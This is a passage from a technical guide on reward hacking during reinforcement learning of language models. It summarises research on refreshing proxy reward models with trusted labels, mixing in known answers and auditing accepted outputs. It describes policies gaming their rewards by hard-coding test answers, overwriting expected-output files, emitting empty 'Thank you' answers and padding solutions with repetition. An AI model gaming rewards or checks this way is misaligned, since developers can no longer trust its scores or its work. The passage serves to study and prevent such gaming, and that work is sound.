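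The results also show why a small random sample early in training can mislead. In the version with visible example tests, most of the early programs that passed only those tests were ordinary mistakes. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer at first, but they eventually dominated. A developer who read a few dozen early failures might have seen only ordinary mistakes.

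## Updating the proxy with new trusted labels during training

Developers can spread their trusted labels over the training run instead of collecting them all beforehand, and use each new batch to correct whichever of the proxy's mistakes the policy has just learned to exploit.

### The loop

Developers begin with a proxy and repeat four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current proxy, running the trusted check on a few outputs at intervals.
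2. Stop near the peak of the gold reward.
3. Collect trusted labels on the outputs that the policy writes at that point.
4. Update the proxy with the new labels and resume training.

In the running example, developers stop training when the share of programs that pass the full suite no longer rises. They run the suite on a few hundred accepted programs and find many that fail on lists where the maximum is repeated. They then add a list such as 7, 7, 4 to the quick tests, and the incorrect program stops earning a reward.

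When the proxy is a reward model, developers usually retrain it on the new labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes updating both the reward model and the policy of an early chat assistant about once a week with fresh human feedback.

Developers can also keep the old proxy and learn a correction to it, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes. In each round, people compare the current policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, such as an older system. Suppose the proxy gives a hack a score of 1 and an honest attempt 0.6, but people prefer the honest attempt. Either raising the honest attempt's score or lowering the hack's could fix the order. The method favors lowering the hack's score, because proxies that get hacked usually give too much reward. It also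 discourages corrections where the proxy and the people already agree. On a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) runs a similar loop without new trusted labels. A second language model periodically reads the policy's outputs and their scores, looks for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. On both tasks tested, the policy did better than one trained on the reward model alone. But the penalties can cover only behaviors the second model recognizes as bad, so the loop depends on that model's judgment instead of the trusted check.

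### Why labels on current outputs are worth more

Suppose the starting policy writes a certain hack once in 1,000 programs. A thousand labels collected before training contain one example on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Once the hack makes up 35% of outputs, a thousand labels collected then contain about 350 examples.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit can compound. The paper studies DPO, in which each batch of labels updates the policy without a separate proxy. Its analysis depends on a number called *coverage*, which compares the policy that writes the responses with the ideal policy that training aims for. The best possible coverage is 1. A coverage of 100 means that some feature of the responses, perhaps their tone, varies 100 times as much under the ideal policy as under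 the current one, so comparisons between the current policy's responses reveal little about tone.

Ignoring constants, the error after training on $n$ comparisons is about $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage. A policy whose parameters are at distance $r$ from the ideal has a coverage of at most $e^{2r}$. If a policy starts at a distance of 2.3 with a coverage of 100, a batch of 400 comparisons brings the distance down to $\sqrt{100/400} = 0.5$. The coverage is then at most $e^1 = 2.7$, so a second batch of 400 brings the distance down to about 0.08. Reaching the same accuracy with responses from only the starting policy would take about 14,700 comparisons instead of 800.

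The first batch has to be large enough for this to work. With 20 comparisons, the distance would fall only from 2.3 to 2.2, and the next batch would be hardly more informative than the first. Batches of 400 can't bring the distance below 0.05, because coverage can't fall below 1. Reducing it further takes larger batches to average out the noise in the labels.

Kim and colleagues show that the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when the labels are for the current policy's outputs, compared with $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case when they are for the starting policy's outputs, where $C$ is the coverage at the start. The proof assumes that the ideal policy belongs to a simple mathematical family and that the labels follow a standard model of preferences. Kim and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons, planned before training, with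 which training reaches the ideal policy in two rounds whatever the starting coverage, so the labeled responses don't have to come from the current policy.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues found that fewer than 20,000 labels collected during training worked as well as 200,000 collected at the start. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, used a larger reward model instead of people to label the comparisons, and updated the proxy after every 64 comparisons. Part of the tenfold advantage came from choosing which responses to compare. They project that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

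### Ye and Benton's experiments

In May 2026, Ye and Benton tested the loop on two tasks with no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writes short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment. A stronger language model stands in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It critiques each output in detail and scores it from 0 to 100. The proxy is a weaker language model that grades in the same way.

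They compared each method with training in which the expert grades every output, which takes about 100,000 samples. They measured the *performance gap recovered*, the share of that training's improvement that a method achieves. For example, if full expert feedback raises the average score from 40 to 60 and another method raises it from 40 to 56, that method recovers 80% of the gap.

They tried two ways to improve the proxy. The first changes only the proxy's prompt, by adding examples of the expert's grading or a rubric that another model writes after comparing the expert's grades with the proxy's. The second fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

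| Task | Proxy | Expert labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Unaided | None for the proxy | 8% |
| Stories | Prompted with rubrics or examples | As few as 1/50 of full feedback | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, ultra-light | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, light | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, heavy | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |
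| Research plans | Unaided | None for the proxy | 39% |
| Research plans | Prompted with rubrics or examples | As few as 1/30 of full feedback | Up to 35% |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned, light | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | 100% |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned, heavy | 6,000, then 3,000 per update | 100% |

The ultra-light setting used up to 20 times fewer expert samples in total than full feedback, and the heavy setting for stories used about three times fewer. For research plans, fine-tuning closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer samples. Prompting helped a lot with the stories but not with the research plans, where the unaided proxy was already better. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from instructions on how to grade.

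Fine-tuning the proxy for stories on a small first batch of labels initially made it agree with the expert less than before, so Ye and Benton recommend a first batch of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 labels. In the lighter settings, training on stories also became unstable in later rounds, which accounts for most of the difference between 80% and 100%. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data differed noticeably, so small differences in the table mean little.

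### What the expert's labels should contain

The expert's written feedback made the proxy much harder to exploit. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as in the heavy setting, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps of every update. The policy took far longer to overoptimize against a proxy trained on full critiques.

The expert can give critiques instead of scores. In another experiment, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the proxy to produce the remaining assessments and scores without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as fine-tuning on the expert's full grading with equal data. Part of the advantage over the score-only proxy may come from reasoning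 about a story before scoring it, since the score-only proxy gives a number immediately.

Choosing samples that looked informative did not help in Ye and Benton's experiments, but it helped Asghari and colleagues. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to predict every preference between them. They then requested a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions differed most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, this meant comparing "positive" with "Neutral" instead of "Positive" with "Positive sentiment." Comparing two equivalent answers gives the proxy almost no information, so a poor choice wastes the label. Selection may have mattered less in Ye and Benton's experiments because a detailed critique of one story is useful whichever story the expert reads.

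Much of the label budget for prompting went to tracking overoptimization rather than improving the proxy. A budget of one-fiftieth of 100,000 is 2,000 labels, and checking ten checkpoints with 100 labels each uses half of them. Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them after a fixed number of steps, and the results didn't depend much on the exact number.

### Measuring whether the proxy still points the right way

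Ye and Benton also looked for a way to judge a proxy without training a policy on it. Let $R(y)$ be the expert's reward for output $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes it. For one prompt, the average expert reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

Suppose a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, $A_P(y)$, so that $\Delta\pi(y) = \eta\,\pi(y)\,A_P(y)$, where η is the size of the step. The expert reward then changes by

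$$\Delta J = \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,A_P(y) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R\,A_P]$$

Advantages average zero, so subtracting the mean from $R$ doesn't change the result. This turns $R$ into the expert's own advantage $A_E$, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\Delta J = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_E\,A_P]$$

The *advantage correlation* for a prompt is the average product divided by both standard deviations, and Ye and Benton average it over prompts. For the four programs in the opening example, the quick tests give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the full suite gives +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The average product is 0.58, so a small step should still improve the policy even though the quick tests reward a hack.

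In some later rounds, however, the expert reward fell even though the correlation was still positive. The formula predicted improvement almost everywhere, including where quality was declining. Ye and Benton think this is partly because some faults, such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length, can make quality collapse suddenly. When such a fault is rare, it hardly affects the correlation.

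The formula also assumes that training can adjust each output's probability separately, but a real model's outputs all share the same parameters. For quick tests that accept every correct program, the average product is $p_G(1 - p)$, where $p_G$ is the share of programs that are correct and $p$ is the share accepted. This is never negative, so the formula cannot predict a decline in correctness. Yet in Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted outputs were hacks at the start.

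The correlation is still useful for comparing proxies of the same type and for monitoring a proxy during a run. It rose after each update, then fell as the policy optimized against the new proxy. It fell fastest for the proxies that were easiest to exploit.

Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert samples to measure the correlation between proxy and expert scores clearly. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the expert grades eight outputs per prompt, the estimate from a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.34. With 100 samples, or about 12 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.10, which is too large to reliably detect a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. With 1,000 samples it is 0.03, which is just enough to detect that fall. Differences between prompts add further noise. Measuring the correlation this precisely uses up most of the labels in an ultra-light update, unless developers also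 train the proxy on them.

### How many rounds help

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds at a smaller scale. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the people. In each round, it labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million.

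The gap between the proxy score and the gold reward narrowed with each round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, as each new batch of labels had less left to correct. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds. Training the proxy on all of them worked best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 nats from the starting policy. Training it only on the latest batch, or on a sample of the same size drawn from every round, worked less well. With small proxies, averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model. With larger proxies, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the labels.

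Fresh labels also helped when the proxy was trained on the latest batch alone. The fourth-round proxy then had no more training data than the first-round proxy, but its labels covered the outputs of a policy trained against the third-round proxy instead of those of the original model. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward stayed positive with the fourth-round proxy but fell below zero with the first-round one.

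### When retraining does not catch up

Fresh labels don't ensure that the loop settles on a good policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a failure in which the policy finds outputs that the proxy overrates, and retraining lowers their scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated outputs. Suppose quality peaks at 300 words, but the proxy can learn only a straight-line relation between length and quality. From short answers it learns that longer is better, and the policy writes more. Once answers pass 300 words, the proxy learns the opposite from new labels, and the policy writes less. If the proxy keeps only recent labels, answers can keep growing and shrinking indefinitely.

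The policy's outputs determine what the proxy learns next, but ordinary training ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term and add it to the reward. In the simplest version, the proxy gives output $y$ a score $r(y)$, its true value is $U(y)$, and the proxy learns by reducing the squared error. One training step on $y$ changes its score by about

$$-\eta\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

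Here η is the learning rate, and $\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$ measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the proxy's parameters. Adding a multiple of this term to the reward penalizes outputs the proxy scores too high and favors those it scores too low.

However, $U(y)$ is the trusted judgment that developers were trying to use sparingly, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested an estimate that compares the proxy before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, they assumed the score was still too high.

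They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each version and compared its answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions with those of a model trained in the ordinary way. Excluding ties, the version with access to true values won 63.2% of the comparisons and the version with the estimate won 54.6%. The first result is little evidence that the method saves labels, because that version used a trusted judgment of all eight candidate responses at every step, and developers with those judgments could choose the best response directly. The second version needed no extra labels, but its lead was 242 wins to 201, with 374 ties, in a single training run.

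In this experiment, a frozen copy of the original model supplied the "true" preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response, while a different model scored the final answers for truthfulness. The corrections may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to the original model.

In a small simulation, Gauthier and colleagues found simpler remedies. The failure was severe when the proxy was a tiny network trained only on its 50 most recent labels. Using a larger network largely prevented it, as did keeping every label (20,000 by the end). Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. The benefit of keeping every label agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that developers should train on all the labels they have.

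### Recovering an overoptimized policy

A better proxy doesn't immediately undo what the policy learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to start each new round: from the original policy, from the policy at the end of the previous round, or from an average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Averaging led to steady improvement overall, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

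A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that the policy still produces. If the original policy writes a good kind of answer 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one. If overoptimization reduces that rate to one in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 does. The new proxy can lower the scores of bad answers, but there is rarely a good one to reward. Wolf and colleagues observed that the variety of the policy's outputs shrank over repeated rounds, which fits this explanation.

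Developers can safely keep training the same policy after updating the proxy if they stop each round in time. Ye and Benton continued from the latest checkpoint in their main experiments and still recovered the full gap with enough labels. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, well past the peak in the early rounds, so their results apply mainly to policies that have already been trained for too long.

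Asghari and colleagues also found that continuously updated policies tended to collapse after a while. They prevented this by adding a small constant to the reward for both responses being compared. For example, when the proxy gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, ordinary training pushes that response up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3. Adding 0.05 to both changes the pushes to +0.35 and −0.25. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse but produced worse policies.

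Restarting takes more computation but no new labels, if the latest proxy can guide a policy all the way from the original model. It may not, because a proxy trained on one policy's mistakes may miss another's. McKinney and colleagues found in 2023 that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new one.

Ye and Benton tested this by training new policies from scratch on the proxies from each round. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps. Policies trained on the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, while the policy trained on the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the original model's outputs, did not. The later proxies were also trained on more labels in total, so the freshness of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

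## Training on a small share of problems with known answers

Developers who retrain the proxy need new trusted labels every time the policy changes. When problems have a single right answer, developers can instead keep the proxy fixed and find the answers to some of the training problems. They can then use each answer to grade every later attempt at that problem, however much the policy has changed. The policy receives true rewards on those problems and proxy rewards on the rest.

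### How true rewards on some problems affect the others

Each update uses a batch that contains both kinds of problem. The policy writes a group of attempts at each one, and in the simplest version an attempt $y$ earns

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} \text{true reward} & \text{if the problem has a known answer} \\ \text{proxy reward} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training computes advantages within each group, so it never compares a true reward with a proxy reward. But training adds up the resulting parameter changes over the whole batch, and the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. So if true rewards make a habit less likely on some problems, it usually becomes less likely on similar problems too.

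A simple calculation gives an idea of how many known answers this takes. Suppose the policy hacks any problem with probability $h$ and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which is right with probability $s$. The proxy accepts both hacks and right answers. If a share $\lambda$ of the problems have known answers, the average reward is

$$(1-\lambda)\left[h + (1-h)s\right] + \lambda(1-h)s = s + h\,(1 - s - \lambda)$$

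Hacking therefore gets a higher expected reward than honest attempts whenever $\lambda$ is below $1 - s$. To remove this advantage, developers need known answers to just over 10% of the problems if 90% of honest attempts are right, and to more than half of the problems if only half of honest attempts are right.

The calculation assumes that the policy hacks problems with known answers as often as problems without them. True rewards don't protect against a hack that works only on the problems without answers if the policy can tell which those are. Suppose developers have full test suites for tasks that process lists but only quick tests for tasks that write files, and the policy learns to overwrite the file that holds the expected output. If this works on every file task but on no list task, the hack will still earn reward however many list tasks have full test suites.

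Choosing the problems to label at random makes the policy less likely to learn to tell labeled problems from unlabeled ones, because no visible feature separates them. The policy could still memorize which problems have true rewards if it sees the same ones many times.

### Step scores and 800 known answers

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested such a mixture in *Stop Summation*, using a proxy that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They trained this *process reward model* on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments about individual steps. They call their training method PURE.

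The usual way to use step scores is to credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues show how this goes wrong on a nine-step solution with three steps of planning and six of calculation. The calculation contains mistakes, and the final answer is wrong. The scores are

$$0.97,\ 0.75,\ 0.99,\ 0.90,\ -0.53,\ 0.70,\ -0.70,\ -0.22,\ -0.32$$

The planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step gets a negative credit. Training on this solution makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. Some policies did learn to describe how they would solve a problem without solving it. Potential-based shaping would take back the credit for planning at the end of the solution, but this scheme does not.

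PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Each step up to the worst one is credited with the worst score, here −0.70, and later steps get 0. In practice, PURE approximates this by multiplying each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

As $T$ decreases, the sum of these terms approaches the minimum. With $T = 1$, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most negative, −0.32.

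A policy can raise the sum of its step scores by adding steps that score well. It can't raise the minimum score this way, but it can by removing steps, and policies trained on step scores alone eventually did so. They answered with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. In the main run, this happened at about training step 270, when the proxy reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run that used only step scores ended in reward hacking.

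Cheng and colleagues then used the known answers to a random 800 of about 8,000 problems. For those 800, they added the advantage from the true reward to the credit from the step scores. For the rest, they used only the credit from the step scores. Training remained stable with this mixture. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
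|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| True rewards on all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, plus true rewards on 10% | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The rise from 49.3% to 53.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 49.3% is reported as the average of five benchmark scores, but those scores average 48.3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions, on which right answers rose from 24 to 33. The average on the other four rose from 45.4% to 46.0%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved checkpoint of each run, so the figures for training on step scores alone don't include the later collapse. The stability of the mixed run is better evidence for the value of the 800 answers.

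The only mixture tried was 10%, though people often quote this result as a rule that 10% is enough. The other runs used step scores with no answers, or answers to every problem with no step scores. No run used only the 800 answered problems, so we can't tell how much the other 7,200 contributed.

Known answers for the same 10% of problems did not prevent collapse in two other settings. When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at about step 25 with or without the 800 answers, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. When they kept the minimum but doubled the weight of the step scores, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. It had started writing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. It collapsed five updates after the first such solutions appeared. Giving repetitive solutions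 a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. Checking more problems against known answers would not have caught these solutions, since their answers were right.

### When the proxy is the model's agreement with itself

Another proxy for math problems is *majority voting*, which treats the policy's most common answer to a problem as the right one. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. Majority voting gives the wrong attempts an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. True rewards would give them −0.77 and +1.29, so this update moves the policy in exactly the wrong direction. Once the policy answers 12 every time, all the advantages are zero, so majority voting can't correct it.

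*When Self-Belief Misleads* confirmed that wrong majority votes cause policies to collapse. Policies trained on majority votes improved at first and then quickly got worse. The votes had been growing less accurate before the policies declined. When the researchers used the true answers to remove every problem with a wrong vote, training stayed stable.

Mixing in some known answers does little about this by itself. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems with answers and 3,000 without, using four measures of the model's confidence or self-agreement as proxies. None beat training on the 1,000 answered problems alone by more than 0.6 points.

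Their own method, TraPO, uses the answered problems to decide which unanswered ones to trust. For each answered problem, it tracks how the share of correct attempts changes during training. For each unanswered problem, it tracks the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer. Of the unanswered problems, it then trains only on those whose curves most resemble the average curve of the answered ones. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

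| Problems with answers | Problems without answers | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Untrained | 19.0% |
| 0 | 45,000 | Best self-agreement or confidence reward | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | True rewards | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | True rewards | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | True rewards | 45.5% |

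With 4,000 known answers, TraPO matched training on all 45,000. But training on those 4,000 alone gave 91% of the full improvement, and training with rewards that used no answers gave 73%, so TraPO had little left to add.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the failure case described above. They provided answers to 1,000 math problems but not to 1,000 problems from other subjects, which a policy can easily distinguish from math. Training on the math problems alone scored 52.1% on three benchmarks outside mathematics. Adding the unanswered problems lowered the score to between 45.8% and 51.9% with the simple mixtures, so the math answers did not make the proxy safe to use on other subjects. TraPO filtered the unanswered problems and reached 56.9%, close to the 57.8% obtained with answers to all 2,000. This is only a partial test of the failure case, because none of the unanswered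 problems contained a loophole of its own.

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that TraPO's filter kept only 12.3% of the unanswered problems on which the majority was right. The paper's method, also called GeoMin, uses the model's internal activations instead. It first trains on the answered problems alone and records how the activations at the end of right attempts differ from those at the end of wrong ones. It then accepts a majority answer if the attempts that gave it resemble right attempts and the others resemble wrong ones. This kept 88.5% of the problems with a correct majority, and 89.5% of the majority answers it accepted were right.

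Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several shares of known answers. The untrained model averaged 29.5% on six math benchmarks.

| Share with known answers | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Majority voting | 42.7% |
| 1% | GeoMin | 44.2% |
| 5% | GeoMin | 46.9% |
| 10% | TraPO | 43.8% |
| 10% | GeoMin | 47.9% |
| 20% | GeoMin | 48.4% |
| 100% | True rewards | 46.7% |

GeoMin did better with 5% of the answers than ordinary training did with all of them. This doesn't show that the other 95% were useless, because GeoMin also triples the advantages on problems where right and wrong attempts are hard to tell apart, and the fully supervised run did not. Without the stage that uses unanswered problems, GeoMin still reached about 46.2% with 10% of the answers. As with TraPO, most of the improvement came from the small answered set or needed no answers.

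### Choosing which problems to label

In those experiments, the problems with answers were a random sample. *When Self-Belief Misleads* instead asks which answers would correct the largest errors in the update. It measures this by the distance between the advantages $A$ that a true answer would give and the advantages $\tilde{A}$ from majority voting:

$$\|A - \tilde{A}\|$$

If the majority is right, the distance is 0 and obtaining the answer changes nothing. The distance is 5.66, the largest possible value for eight attempts, in the example where a wrong answer beat the right one by five to three. If the three minority attempts had also been wrong, every true advantage would be zero and the distance would be 2.83. Using the known answer would then prevent a harmful update but couldn't provide a useful one. Labels are therefore most useful on problems that the policy sometimes solves but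 usually gets wrong in the same way.

Developers can't calculate this distance before they have the correct answer, so the paper's method, CARE, trains two small networks to predict it. The networks use the spread of answers, the lengths of the attempts and the model's internal activations. The first network picks the problems whose majority answer is most likely to be right, usually a quarter of each batch, and CARE trains on those majority answers. The second ranks the remaining problems by their predicted distance. CARE requests the correct answers for the top-ranked problems, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

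| Model | No answers | Random 20% | 20% chosen by CARE | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Using true answers for a random 20% of the problems worked no better than using none, because majority voting on the other 80% still led to collapse. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than training on all the problems this way. CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the performance gap between training with no true answers and training with all of them.

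Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping doubtful problems. The researchers tried choosing the 20% by the true distance, which requires knowing every answer, and trained on majority votes for the rest. This did worse than CARE on all three models, and on the smallest it did no better than using no known answers.

CARE may also have used answers to more than 20% of the problems. The 20% limit applies to each batch, and training went through the problems twice. If CARE requested answers to different problems the second time, it used answers to as many as 40% of them.

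### Restricting the direction of updates

Developers can also use trusted data to limit how the policy's parameters change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noticed that the main direction of change stays fairly constant in a run without hacking. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity of these directions was about 0.8 in such a run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack.

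Their method starts with a short supervised run on clean data. For each weight matrix, they compute the change that this run produced and find the $K$ output directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ that account for most of it, with strengths $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with

$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\, u_i u_i^{\top} G$$

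This method keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the trusted directions and gives more weight to the stronger directions. For example, two directions with strengths 3 and 1 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and math problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, while the true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. With 1, 5 or 10 trusted directions, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 at the end of that pass. Using 5 or 10 directions delayed hacking by only about 200 steps, while training with one direction had not reached the same level of hacking after 400. A tighter restriction gives more protection but leaves the policy less room to learn.

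The method uses trusted data, collected once, for supervised training and needs no true rewards during reinforcement learning. Deng, Huang and colleagues don't give the size of the clean run, so their result can't be compared with the label budgets above. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole. The method also wouldn't block a hack that changes the parameters along a trusted direction.

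### Whether there is a general percentage

The percentage of problems with known answers in one project is hard to apply to another, partly because studies calculate it differently. TraPO's "10%" comes from comparing its 4,000 known answers with the 45,000 in the fully supervised run, but a quarter of the problems it trained on had known answers. In PURE, 10% is the share of training problems that had known answers.

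The same share can also give very different results. Yang and colleagues varied both the number of problems and the share with answers, and measured TraPO's average accuracy.

| Total problems | 12.5% with answers | 25% with answers | 50% with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| 2,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 41.5% |
| 4,000 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |

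When 25% of the problems had known answers, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 45.6% as the number of problems grew. The number of known answers predicts accuracy better than their share does. With 2,000 known answers, for example, TraPO reached 43.8% when half of the problems had known answers and 44.1% when an eighth did. Repeated runs varied by about 0.4 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

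A small number of known answers may be less effective outside mathematics. These models had already learned a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning, and self-agreement alone produced about three-quarters of the possible improvement in the TraPO and GeoMin experiments. *When Self-Belief Misleads* includes a test on logic puzzles where this did not hold. Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.6% after training on majority votes, 6.4% with a random 20% of the answers and 20.9% with all of them. CARE reached 21.0% with its chosen 20%, so choosing the answers well mattered far more than the percentage used. That run trained on no majority votes, so all of its improvement came from the known answers.

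Some evidence comes from outside mathematics and puzzles. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe *DE-Venus*, a software framework that includes TraPO and GeoMin, and report a business application with a fixed budget of 500 labels. Adding unlabeled examples to the training, while accounting for how reliable their inferred rewards were, improved a credit-assignment measure by up to 14 points. The budget is a number of labels, not a share, so other developers can't infer from it what percentage they would need.

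The simple calculation at the start of this section suggests that no single share would work, because the share needed depends on how often honest attempts succeed, which differs between tasks and changes during training. It also depends on whether the policy treats problems with and without known answers alike. Developers can test this by obtaining answers to a few of the problems trained with the proxy reward and keeping those answers out of training. If the proxy reward on these problems rises while the true reward falls, the known answers used in training are not preventing the policy from exploiting the proxy, and developers need answers to problems of this kind.

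## Checking a share of the outputs that the proxy accepts

Once developers know the answer to a problem, they can grade every later attempt at it with almost no extra work. A full test suite, however, has to run again on each new program, so developers may be able to audit only some of the programs that the quick tests accept. They then have to choose which programs to audit and what reward to give a hack when they catch one.

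### The break-even audit rate

Comparing average rewards gives a first idea of how many audits are enough. The comparison is elementary arithmetic and does not come from a published paper. Suppose a program that passes the quick tests earns $a$, an honest failure earns $b$ and a caught hack earns $c$, and developers audit each pass with probability $p$. A hack then earns $(1-p)a + pc$ on average. This is less than an honest failure earns only when

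$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

If a caught hack gets the same reward as a failure, the right side is 1, so hacking has a higher expected reward than failing unless developers audit every pass. Penalizing caught hacks more than failures lowers this threshold. With $a$ = 3.5 and $b$ = 0.5, the threshold is one half when $c$ = −2.5 and one fifth when $c$ = −11.5.

This threshold is only a guide for GRPO, which compares a hack with the average of its group rather than with an honest failure. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 correct programs, three failures and one hack, and developers audit a third of the passes with $c$ = −2.5. The hack earns 1.5 on average, which is more than a failure earns but well below the group's average of 2.8, so training tends to make it less likely. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of a heavier penalty. Developers don't have to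 audit every pass with the same probability.

### Two environments where models learn to hack

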